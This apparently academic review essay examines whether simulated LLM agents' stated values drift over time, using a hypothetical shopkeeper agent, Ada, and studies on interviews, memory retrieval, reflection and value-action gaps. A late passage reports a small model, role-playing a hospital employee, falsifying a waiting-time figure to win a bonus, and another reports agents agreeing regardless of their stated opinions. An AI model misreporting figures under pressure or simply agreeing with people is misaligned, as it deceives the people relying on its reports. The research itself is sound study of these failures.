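An earlier answer may influence a model more when the model treats it as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two latitudes for a city and then let them reconsider. Before the second choice, the model usually received advice from a fictitious second model. The model's first answer was visible in half of the conditions and replaced by "xx" in the other half.

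Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. It never changed its answer when that answer was visible and the advice was blank. When the researchers told it that the visible answer came from a different model, it switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made it less likely to switch.

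Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a task about even numbers, the model abandoned its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, but when the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one, it abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

These were factual questions with one-letter answers. Interviews about values often ask for reasons too, so the agent writes something closer to a short essay. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested how writing an essay affects later ratings. GPT-4o wrote an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or about the normal distribution, and then answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales. The prompt described the questions as an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the essay.

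The ratings still moved in the direction of the essay. In the larger of the two experiments, with 900 trials, the model was either assigned a particular essay or told that it could choose freely but that one side would be more useful. The average ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays differed by 1.8 standard deviations when the model had no choice and by 2.3 when it supposedly had one.

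People's attitudes also shift more when they believe they chose to argue for a position. Psychologists usually explain this as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. Lehr and colleagues considered whether GPT-4o's answers shifted simply because favourable text in a prompt makes favourable answers more likely. They accept that this may explain part of the shift, but argue that it wouldn't predict a larger shift under free choice. They conclude that the model has a functional counterpart of human selfhood.

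Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) challenged this conclusion in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first experiment three times, varying whether the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The ratings shifted with the essay in both cases, so the model doesn't have to write the essay for its ratings to shift. They attributed the effect of choice to language models' general sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, but did not rerun the choice experiment. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had never claimed the model was sentient, and that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

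Authorship appears to have mattered for the latitudes but not for the essays, perhaps because the essays had more content. A bare "b" gives a model no reason to prefer b except that it has already chosen it, whereas an essay contains arguments and praise that can influence the next answer whoever wrote them. An interview contains both kinds of text. Ada's "8" might influence her later ratings only because she gave it, while her explanation of why fairness matters could influence them even if a neighbour had said it.

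The essay was still in the prompt when GPT-4o gave its ratings. The shift might have disappeared once the essay was gone, so it isn't evidence of drift.

### What a question does to an internal state

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether a rating describes the state an agent was in just before the question. They studied four mood-like states in eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each state they trained a probe, a formula that estimates from a model's internal activations how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it is. Each model then held 100 ten-turn conversations.

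After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate a state, such as how happy it was "right now", from 0 to 9. They removed the question and answer before the conversation continued. This let them compare the probe's reading at the start of the answer with its reading at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, when no rating question was in the model's context.

The two readings differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the model's previous response shifted the state just as far, so the mention of feelings can't be the main cause. All the questions used the same template, which required an answer containing only a number, and the switch to that format may account for much of the shift.

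The ratings mostly tracked the state after the question. When a rating was significantly and positively associated with its probe, the probe explained on average 13.6% of the variation in ratings if the researchers read it after the question, and 2.0% if they read it before. Ratings also tended to be no more closely related to the matching probe than to a probe for another state.

Over the ten turns, average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for all three fell. If the probes are accurate, a researcher who had only the ratings would have reported a trend in the wrong direction. But Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may measure the emotion expressed in the text rather than a separate internal state.

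The experiment is a good reason not to treat a number as a measure of an agent's state before the question, but it provides little evidence about whether questions change values. A question could shift Ada's mood by three standard deviations without changing how she ranks fairness and profit, because a mood can vary from one message to the next while a value is supposed to hold across situations. The researchers also discarded each question, so they did not test whether the shift would have lasted. To learn about values, they would have to keep the question in the conversation for some agents and compare those agents' later choices with those of agents that were not asked.

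### Hiding drift and causing it

Suppose Ada would rate fairness at 6 on day 15 if she had no record of the first interview. However, her prompt contains her earlier answer of 8, and the model gives that answer and her current view equal weight, so she answers 7. The researcher sees a fall of 1 instead of 2 because of Ada's commitment to her first answer.

Questions can also change an agent. In a classic experiment on people, participants rated some consumer items, chose one of two to take home, and then rated the items again. They rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes a version of this experiment for simulated agents. An interviewer who makes Ada choose between fairness and profit puts her through the same procedure. She may pick fairness by a narrow margin and later rate the two much further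 apart. If her choice also became a reflection that appeared in her prompt when she dealt with customers, the interview might change her conduct as well as her answers, leading her to treat customers more generously.

An interviewer who argues with the agent could push it the other way. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence in that answer about 2.6 times as much as ideal Bayesian reasoning would. Supporting advice had close to the ideal effect. If values behave similarly, a sceptical "Are you sure?" could move Ada more than an approving remark would, and the effect could carry over into later interviews through a transcript that preserved the exchange.

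If an agent could see its earlier ratings, a steady series of ratings is weak evidence that its values are steady. A change after an interview may be a response to the interviewer.

### Side queries

In a side query, a researcher puts the question to a copy of the agent's current context, then discards the question and answer. This keeps the interview from affecting what the agent does later. The software would save Ada's complete state at the end of day 1, question a copy, and delete that copy. The original Ada would begin day 2 with no record of the interview.

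Kumaran and colleagues used the same idea when they recorded a model's confidence in its first choice and then hid that choice from it. Martorell and Bianchi used side queries throughout, so their ratings could not influence later turns.

A side query leaves the agent unchanged only if the copy includes everything that the interview might alter. A researcher who questions the live agent and only deletes the transcript can leave traces. In Smallville, for instance, retrieval ranks memories partly by how recently the software last retrieved them, so an interview about fairness would move Ada's memories of fairness up the ranking even if none of the interview were stored. A running summary, or a memory service that the researcher doesn't control, could also retain traces of the interview.

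Answers can also influence each other within a copy. If a researcher asks one copy 20 questions, the first answer is in the prompt for the other 19. Using a separate copy for each question avoids this. Averaging out noise with eight copies per question takes 160 short interviews per date, still far less work than simulating another fortnight.

A side query does not give an undisturbed measurement either. The displacement of 3.1 standard deviations occurred in side queries, because the model still had to read the question before it could answer. Discarding the copy protects Ada's later behaviour from the interview, but the question's wording and her guesses about what the researcher wants can still affect her answer.

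### The Solomon four-group design

When an agent can't be copied, for example because it runs on a company's platform or acts on services outside the simulation, a researcher can measure reactivity with a design that the psychologist Richard Solomon published in 1949. The design is also a good way to check that supposedly harmless side queries don't affect the agent.

The researcher interviews half of the agents at the start. Half of the interviewed agents and half of the others then go through the experience under study, and the researcher interviews every agent at the end. Suppose the agents are shopkeepers like Ada and the experience is a robbery on day 10. The table gives invented average ratings of fairness on day 15.

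| | Robbed | Not robbed | Effect of the robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed on day 1 | 7.0 | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| Not interviewed on day 1 | 7.6 | 7.8 | −0.2 |

A study that interviewed every agent on both dates would report that the robbery lowered the rating by a full point. A control group of agents that escaped the robbery wouldn't reveal the problem, because those agents would have given the early interview too. Among agents without an early interview, the robbery lowered the rating by only 0.2. The difference between the two effects is

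−1.0 − (−0.2) = −0.8,

so four-fifths of the apparent effect depended on the first interview. Perhaps the early questions left the agents with reflections about fairness, and the robbery then gave them a reason to revise those reflections. The interview also had a small effect of its own: among the agents that escaped the robbery, it raised the final rating from 7.8 to 8.0.

The fall of 1.0 could still be a real change in the interviewed agents, but it would be a poor estimate of how robberies affect agents that haven't been interviewed. We also can't tell from the final ratings alone whether the interview changed the agents' values or just their answers. If the effects were reversed, with −0.2 after an early interview and −1.0 without one, the agents would most likely be repeating their first answers, which would hide most of the drift.

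The design needs a lot of data. If individual ratings have a standard deviation σ and each group has *n* independent agents, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is

√(4σ²/n) = 2σ/√n.

With σ = 1 and 25 agents per group, the standard error is 0.4, so a difference of −0.8 is only two standard errors from zero. Each agent should also come from a separate run of the town, because an interviewed agent may tell its neighbours about the questions. Four groups of 25 would therefore take 100 runs.

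The comparison is more precise when every run starts from the same point. *Calibrating the Instrument* (Degli Esposti, 2026) describes an experiment that recreated the same simulated population for each version of a public announcement. In a separate test with 120 invented residents, a single resident's repeated answers were about half as noisy as a comparison between residents had suggested. If starting every run from the same saved Ada halved σ to 0.5, the standard error with 25 runs per group would fall to 0.2, and a difference of −0.8 would be hard to attribute to chance.

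Degli Esposti also included a placebo, an announcement unrelated to the subject of the study. An interview study could do the same by adding two groups, one robbed and one not, that would answer equally long questions about shelf space and opening hours on day 1. If the robbery lowered their fairness ratings by 1.0 as well, the cause would be answering questions, whatever the topic. If it lowered them by only 0.2, the questions about fairness would be responsible.

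## Can memory and reflection create or hide drift?

Even in a side query, the prompt includes only the memories that the software selects. Some are observations, and others are conclusions the model wrote during reflection. By day 15, Ada's memory stream holds two more weeks of both. Her answer about fairness can change because the software selects different memories, or stay the same because it keeps selecting the sentence she started with.

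### The retrieval rule

In Smallville, the software gives every record in the memory stream a score and fills the prompt from the top of the ranking. Park and colleagues calculate it as

**score = α<sub>recency</sub> × recency + α<sub>importance</sub> × importance + α<sub>relevance</sub> × relevance,**

with all three weights (α) set to 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for each game hour since the software last retrieved the record, so it halves in just under six days. Importance is the model's rating from 1 to 10, which it gives once, when the record is created. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current question or situation. The software converts both texts into lists of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales each component so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1.

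Only relevance depends on the question. Suppose that on day 15 Ada's memory stream includes the founding sentence about a fair deal, which has an importance of 8. The software last retrieved it nearly nine days ago. The stream also includes a record from this morning, with an importance of 5, of Ada refusing to share flour with a neighbour. The relevance scores below are invented.

| Question | Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
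|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What do you value?" | Fair deal | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.97 | **1.95** |
| "What do you value?" | Refusal | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 1.70 |
| "What have you done lately?" | Fair deal | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| "What have you done lately?" | Refusal | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.80 | **2.19** |

If the prompt has room only for memories that score above 1.8, Ada answers the question about values from the founding sentence and the question about recent events from the refusal. She sounds as fair as ever in the first answer and much less fair in the second, although she gives both at the same moment. A researcher who asked about values on day 1 and about recent events on day 15 could therefore report drift, while one who asked about values on both days could report no change. A larger prompt would hold both memories, but in a long enough run the software would still have to leave some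 memories out.

The weights also matter. Doubling the weight on recency would make the refusal score higher even for "What do you value?", by 2.65 to 2.15. Importance ratings have a similar influence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook with a hands-on simulation, reports that giving negative memories higher importance scores was enough to shift agents' behaviour measurably over time.

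The Smallville interviews show signs of the same effect. When asked about his interests, Klaus mentioned writing and his research on gentrification. When asked in the same interview what inspired him most, he added local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature, which sound more like his neighbours' interests. Tom Moreno remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the software had retrieved his memory of the plan but not of the invitation.

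### How the agent's self-description is rebuilt

Many prompts in Smallville begin with a paragraph describing the agent. The software rebuilds this paragraph at regular intervals from three searches of the memory stream: the agent's "core characteristics", "current daily occupation" and "feeling about his recent progress in life". The model summarises the results of each search, and the software adds the agent's name, age and a few fixed traits. The software uses the same paragraph until the next update when the agent plans its day, reacts to events or talks to a neighbour.

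A search for Ada's core characteristics would probably find the sentence about a fair deal, and each time it did, the sentence's recency would return to 1. In the example above, this would raise its score from 1.95 to 2.75 for the question about values and from 1.18 to 1.98 for the question about recent events. Both new scores are above the cut-off, so Ada would now retrieve her founding principle even when asked what she had done that morning. The rule therefore tends to reinforce whatever the summary already contains.

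The summary could also entrench a new tendency. If a reflection such as "Ada looks after her own stock first" ranked high enough to enter the summary, it would be in the prompt the next time a neighbour asked for flour. An accident of retrieval could then change how she treats people. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) describes most of the design as a series of summaries, from the selection of memories to the reflections and the self-description. Each summary omits some information, and later decisions depend on what remains.

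### Masking

Memory can hide drift when the original persona stays in the prompt and the model interprets conflicting events to fit that persona. Ada might explain refusing a neighbour flour this morning by saying, "I was saving the flour for people who need it most." If she refuses every neighbour for a week and gives a reason like this each time, her interviews will sound the same as they did on day 1.

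Keeping the persona in the prompt holds an agent's self-presentation steady. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested six models as actors in simulated stories and scored how well their knowledge, relationships and traits matched the assigned character. With the persona in the prompt, average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median run showed no trend. Without it, the actor had to infer the character from the story so far, and scores fell as the transcript grew.

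The persona also affected decisions, so the flat scores don't prove that it was hiding anything. The actor with the persona disagreed with the version without it at about one decision point in four. The persona determined the action in 54% to 68% of these disagreements for five of the models, but in only 36% for Gemini. Its influence on actions could therefore differ considerably between models even when their character scores stayed steady.

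Summaries can also have a stabilising effect. *MemoryForge* (2026) generates a life history for a persona at several levels of detail. In a test with 50 personas that removed each level in turn, the coarse summaries of whole periods of life, which the paper calls "global identity anchors", were especially important for consistent answers. An agent with such an anchor may give coherent answers because it has a good summary of its past, regardless of its recent actions.

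*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from persistent agents whose persona information remained in context. Placing the persona at the system level made the agents enact it reliably. After the researchers removed it from the system level, the conversation history sometimes sustained the persona and sometimes undermined it. A conversation could also appear to recover while the agent still failed to identify as the persona, so an interviewer who judged by the flow of the conversation would have missed the change.

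But a fixed persona doesn't always outweigh an agent's memories. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which 50 agents posted and exchanged messages on three social platforms. Each agent had an unchanging persona prompt and wrote its own memories. In a separate run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave copies of ordinary agents either the authoritarian agent's memories or its persona, and tested the copies with a battery of personality tests.

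Across 20 recipients, transplanting either the authoritarian agent's memory or its persona moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards that agent, and memory had a slightly larger effect. The researchers also restarted the world with two agents' memories and conversation histories swapped. Each agent kept its own persona prompt but behaved like the other from its next turn.

The two effects add up to more than 100%, which suggests that they overlap. The authoritarian's memories were written by an agent playing an authoritarian, so an agent that receives them also receives some of the persona. Alisch and colleagues similarly point out that an anxious persona is more likely than a task-focused one to record that somebody ignored it. This could help mask drift in Ada's case. If her persona makes generous acts seem more worth recording than refusals, her memory stream will make her conduct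 look fairer than it was.

All 20 recipients received the same donor's history, in one world and on one model. Receiving a stranger's whole history is also a much bigger change than living through two ordinary weeks. The experiment shows that accumulated memory can override a persona, but not how often this happens gradually.

### Manufacture

Memory can also create drift by turning a few events into a trait. Smallville's reflection prompt requires five "high-level insights" on each question, with citations to the supporting records, whether or not the records justify that many.

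Reflections can cite earlier reflections. Suppose the model generates the reflection "Ada is protective of her stock" from this morning's refusal. The next day, it may cite both that reflection and the refusal as evidence that "Ada puts her own security before her neighbours' needs". The new conclusion appears to have two pieces of evidence, but both come from one refusal over a sack of flour. An interviewer who hears Ada repeat the conclusion might reasonably infer that she now ranks security above benevolence.

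Embellishments can enter memory the same way. If Ada tells a neighbour that she has "always" had to watch her stock, the software records the conversation, and she can treat the exaggeration as evidence in a later reflection.

The best evidence that rewriting distorts memory comes from tests of problem-solving. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions, then tried the puzzles again with the lessons in its prompt. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

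The solutions were correct and identical in both conditions, so the repeated rewriting was at fault. Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped unlike cases together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew rules that were too narrow when its examples were too similar. Dropped conditions are the most obvious danger for values. "Ada refused to share flour while the mill was closed" could easily become "Ada refuses to share". If each rewriting has a 10% chance of losing the words about the mill, there is about a 35% chance that they will remain after ten rewritings.

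Newer models had the same problem. Four coding agents with full control over their own memory all improved at first and then declined, including one running on GPT-5.5, which fell from a peak of 80% to 68%. Keeping the raw records worked about as well as most methods for extracting lessons from them.

These results show only that the mechanism exists, because a lesson about a puzzle can be wrong in a way that a reflection about oneself can't. There is less evidence on values themselves. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives only a conceptual illustration of how repeated summarising might change the intensity of a preference. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, predict that errors will grow faster than the number of irreversible summaries, but stay flat if the agent can go back to the original records. They add that researchers almost never measure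 the effects of repeated summarising, and that a summary written before anyone knows the question will sooner or later omit something needed to answer it. This applies to Ada's reflections, which the model writes long before an interviewer asks about fairness.

A distorted memory can affect what an agent does as well as what it says. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as thrift or impatience in agents' memories, then gave the agents professional tasks to which those preferences didn't apply. The agents chose worse settings for their software tools because of these preferences in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. If reflection wrongly summarised one refusal as a general preference for caution, that error could plausibly cause a real change in Ada's conduct in the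 same way.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory and suggests making the agent cite specific episodes for every conclusion. Smallville's reflections already include citations. These don't prevent the error, but they let a researcher trace a conclusion about Ada's priorities back to the original observations and count the separate events. Rerunning the reflection ten times on the same records would also help. If only two of the ten runs conclude that Ada puts security first, that conclusion reflects sampling more than what happened to her during the fortnight.

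### MicroVerse

The desert simulation MicroVerse records such changes as they happen. Its 25 agents range from deeply helpful to ruthless, and they compete for water. A central well produces about 37 units per turn. Each agent loses one, two or three units per turn, depending on the condition, so the full group needs 25, 50 or 75.

Each agent writes its own memories and scores them for importance. When the scores of new memories reach a threshold, the software shows the agent its most important memories, its fixed original identity and its editable current identity, and prompts the agent to decide whether the current identity should change.

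Ng and colleagues ran two studies on Claude Haiku 4.5. One varied only the reflection threshold, with a single 40-turn run at each level.

| Reflection threshold | Identities changed (of 25) | Average turn of first change | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

The pattern matches simple arithmetic. If an agent records memories worth four points per turn, it can reflect four times in 40 turns with a threshold of 40, twice with 80 and once with 150. A researcher who compared the runs without knowing about the threshold might conclude that one society was five times as prone to drift as another, when its agents simply had more opportunities to rewrite themselves. But the numbers are small, and even if all the agents were independent, a split as uneven as five and one would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

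The other, earlier study varied the scarcity of water. It had nine runs of up to 300 turns, with a threshold of 60. The agents added 111 moral boundaries to their identities, of which 27 (24%) concerned self-deception, the largest group in a review that the researchers carried out after seeing the data. For example, a disgraced negotiator named Seraveth wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

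The set-up, rather than hard-won self-knowledge, may have produced these additions. Agents saw the two identities side by side on every turn, not only during reflection, and this display may itself suggest change. The instructions for scoring memories reserved a 10 for "betraying or upholding a value that is central to who you are", so memories about values triggered reflection fastest and were the most likely to be shown during it. The opening instructions to agents also ended with "become whoever you become". However, the reflection prompt called the absence of change "the expected outcome", which may have discouraged revision. Ng and colleagues plan to measure these effects by testing a reflection prompt that leaves out the original identity.

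Deaths also bias the evidence, because an agent has to live long enough to reflect. Hale, the water trader who revised his identity five times in one run, died before reflecting in six of the other eight runs. His story of gradual self-discovery comes from an unusually long life. An agent that revises so often can also contribute several of the 111 boundaries, so the 27 about self-deception may come from fewer than 27 agents.

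Counting boundaries can also exaggerate moral change. In one run with the mildest scarcity, the ruthless characters had a net gain of nine boundaries. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and kept only boundaries that protected other people, the net gain was one. Their coding combined keyword rules with one person's corrections, and no independent raters have checked it.

With one model and so few runs, MicroVerse can't show whether scarcity changes agents' stated values. But its threshold study suggests that the amount of recorded change depends on how often the software lets agents make changes. Researchers who compare drift across simulations should therefore report the number of reflections alongside the number of revisions.

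### Is a consistent self-story an artefact?

Researchers disagree about what it shows when an agent always explains its conduct in terms of the same values. Some attribute the consistency to the software, which repeatedly adds the persona to the prompt. Others think that giving a consistent account of itself is part of what it means for such an agent to have values.

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, give the sceptical view a precise form. They distinguish "talking like a stable self" from being organised like one. An agent might correctly state its name, role and principles in separate answers without ever having all of them in the prompt when it makes a decision. They propose two scores:

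- **Weak persistence** is the share of time periods in which every part of the agent's identity is active at some point.
- **Strong persistence** is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step.

Suppose Ada's identity consists of being a shopkeeper and believing in a fair deal. Each fact appears in at least one prompt on each of 14 days, but the two appear in the same prompt on only five of those days. Her weak persistence is 1, and her strong persistence is 5/14, or about 0.36. She could give perfect interviews while running her shop without any reference to fairness on the other nine days.

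A model can also invent a past that suits the persona. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) gives the example of asking an agent where it found the best matcha when it lived in Japan. An agent with only a public profile will describe a tea shop in Kyoto, an answer that fits the persona but has no basis in the agent's history.

The opposing view is that it is odd to dismiss the persona as interference, because Ada consists only of a model, a persona, a memory stream and the rules that connect them. *Position* (2025), which questions whether language-model agents are normal agents, treats consistency between an agent's descriptions, actions and objectives as a precondition for identifying it as an agent. If Ada described herself in contradictory ways from one hour to the next, it would be unclear whose values were supposed to have drifted. People also interpret their lapses in the light of their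 principles, and a generous person who turns away one neighbour may well be right to call it an exception.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts part of each argument. It holds that values require an integrated self-model, though not a conscious one, and must constrain how an agent represents reasons and consequences. Instructions that anyone could replace by editing a prompt don't meet this standard. It calls reliable self-report "neither necessary nor sufficient".

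The disagreement is partly about what an experiment would prove. If a researcher deleted the sentence about a fair deal and Ada became selfish, a sceptic would say that her fairness had only ever been a line of text, while a defender would say that the researcher had made a different agent. The prompts behind her decisions would be more useful evidence. If the founding sentence is in the prompt when a neighbour asks for flour, and it changes what she does, it is reasonable to count it among her values. If it appears only when an interviewer asks what she values, her consistency is an artefact of the interview.

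Not every revision to an agent's persona has to count as a loss of identity. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) compared agents whose personality traits could change through experience with agents whose traits were frozen. The changeable traits did move, but starting and final scores still correlated at 0.96 for one trait and 0.99 for the other, so agents that began high mostly stayed high. The update rules limited how far a trait could move, which made some continuity likely from the start. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) controls change more tightly. It treats an agent's story about itself as one of three layers of the persona, alongside its traits and its habitual ways of adapting. It revises the lasting persona only after identifying the cause of a change, interpreting what the change means for the character, and testing the revision in behaviour.

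That is a stricter standard than either Smallville or MicroVerse applies, and it addresses the need, raised in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026), to separate intended development from artefactual change in long studies. If Ada tells an interviewer on day 15 that she has learned to look after herself first, she may be describing a real lesson of the shortage or repeating a reflection based on one refusal. Researchers can check the records behind the reflection to see how many events support it, but they need her later choices to tell whether she acts on it.

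## Do agents act on the values they state?

Twelve agents in Smallville were invited to Isabella's Valentine's Day party, and five came. The researchers interviewed the other seven. Three mentioned conflicts; Rajiv, a painter, said he was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested in the party but had made no plan to go.

In the action log, the seven agents who missed the party look the same, because none of them went to the café. The interviews show which agents had a conflict but not why four interested agents stayed away. The software may not have retrieved the invitation when they planned their day. They may have expressed interest only to be polite to the interviewer, or they may have preferred what they did instead. A researcher faces the same uncertainty when Ada says that everyone deserves a fair deal and then keeps her flour. Anyone who compared her interview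 from day 1 with her log from day 15 could easily mistake a mismatch that had been there all along for drift.

### Questionnaires and choices

The simplest test is to ask a model about a value and then have it choose between actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested 56 of Schwartz's more specific values in every combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work or religion. The model rated its agreement with each value and, in a separate prompt, chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The rating and the choice conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs, depending on the model.

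Their main measure, the F1 score, makes the models look less alike. If *m* is the number of pairs in which the model rejected a value and also chose the action against it, and *d* is the number of conflicting pairs, then

F1 = 2m / (2m + d).

Pairs in which the model endorsed the value both times don't count toward the score. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.564 and GPT-3.5-turbo only 0.179, although their conflict rates were 15.5% and 19.2%. By these figures, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value in about a fifth of the pairs but chose the action against it in only about 3%. It seems to have usually chosen the action that expressed the value, whatever the value was. Claude Sonnet 4 usually erred in the other direction, endorsing a value and then choosing the action against it in 903 of its 1,106 conflicts.

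People's choices don't match their questionnaire answers very well either. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 55 people a values questionnaire and a series of dilemmas based on Reddit posts, and kept the 47 people who had paid attention. Each option in a dilemma expressed a different one of Schwartz's ten values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. The difference between those correlations means little because each profile has only ten values. Some of the human mismatch is noise, since people who saw the same dilemma twice in a session gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time.

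In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured how likely eight open-weight models were to write particular replies to 104 real questions from chatbot users and advice seekers. Each question had five possible replies. People had previously rated how closely each reply resembled their own thinking, and a reply was labelled with a value if it appealed to people who held that value. To score a model on a value, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the replies with that label for each question, then averaged the results across questions.

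Two versions of the values questionnaire ranked each model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the reply probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28. For personality traits, the correlations between questionnaires and reply probabilities were 0.26 and 0.11. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which replies they identified with, so the two kinds of measure are related.

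Song and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the questionnaire items, which often make it obvious what they measure. A model can recognise that several items are about the same value and answer them alike. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the value less obvious, the answers became less consistent. Ada might likewise answer ten questions about fairness consistently and then reply to a customer quite differently. Demographic personas changed the models' questionnaire answers in human-like ways but did not produce such changes in the reply probabilities. Ada's persona states a value outright, which those personas didn't, so her replies might follow it more closely.

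### Tests with role-playing agents

In the Trust Game, one player receives $10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how traits such as age, education and openness would affect trust or the amount sent. The models then took the first player's role as 50 personas. The table shows the median rank correlation between the models' predictions and their play.

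| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups trust others more, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Which groups trust others more, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

These correlations are rough, because some traits have very few levels. US citizenship has two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1, and random guessing would give a perfect score half the time. The dollar predictions also overstated the share of variation that openness explained, by about 55 percentage points for every model. The models predicted that open-minded people would send much more money, but when playing open-minded people, they sent only slightly more.

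The predictions concerned groups of people, not an agent's own values. In a second experiment, which was closer to an interview, the model played a single persona and forecast its own transfers over six rounds against an opponent that always returned the same amount. Forecasts further ahead were mostly less accurate. If Ada said on day 1 how much flour she would share on day 15, she might well be wrong even if her values stayed the same.

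Conversation is a form of action too, and it fills much of the log in most simulated towns. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) asked agents what they thought about one of nine topics, from taxes to Coca-Cola, and how easily others could change their minds. They then paired the agents for a conversation, and a model judge rated how much they agreed by the end, from 1 to 5. Agents with similar opinions agreed more, but pairs with directly opposite opinions still averaged between 3.5 and 3.7, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3.

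If persuasion explained this, the pairs that called themselves easier to persuade should have agreed more. But among pairs with opposite opinions, only 6 of 28 combinations of openness produced more agreement than two agents who had both described themselves as stubborn. Mooney and colleagues estimate that opposed pairs should have averaged 1.8, but they assume that agents ought to disagree as readily as they agree, which polite people don't always do.

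The seven small models in the study, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all showed the same pattern. Agreement fell as opinions diverged and rose with openness, but no model disagreed as strongly as the researchers expected. Two agents who both disliked something also agreed less than two who both liked it. If larger models behave similarly, Ada could lose her belief in fairness without her conversations visibly changing, because she would agree with her neighbours either way.

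### Adding and removing pressure

A mismatch between an agent's judgement and its action isn't enough to identify the cause. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, had Claude and GPT models write 248 scenarios with a temptation to break a rule or norm, and a twin of each without the temptation. In one scenario, Dana reports waiting times for a hospital. The average wait is 38 minutes, and a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When the prompt asked which option Dana should choose, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently picked the honest figure. When it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. In the twin, which has no bonus or threat to her job, it did so in no more than half of the runs.

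In the scenarios where the pressure seemed to have some effect, the model took the action it had judged wrong 19% of the time, compared with 10% in the twins. Chance could just about explain that difference. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model gave to each option, showed a smaller but clearer effect.

The 10% gap also matters because it appeared with nothing at stake. One likely reason is that the model reasoned before it judged but had to choose its action with a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its own judgement. If simulated agents can reflect in interviews but must choose their actions immediately, that difference alone could therefore produce a gap between what they say and what they do.

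The gap also depends on training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the gap, but Reblitz-Richardson did not detect it in Tulu 3, which a different organisation trained from the same base weights. If a provider replaced the model halfway through a simulation, Ada's answers could stay the same while her behaviour changed.

### Evidence of more order

Some experiments find a closer relationship between values and behaviour. Yehudai and colleagues prompted models with a single dominant value and also gave them five measures of behaviour. They compared the links between the models' values and behaviour with those found in human studies. The correlation between the two patterns averaged 0.46 to 0.68, depending on the model. It was highest for a charity game, at 0.78, and lowest for a helpfulness scale, at 0.39.

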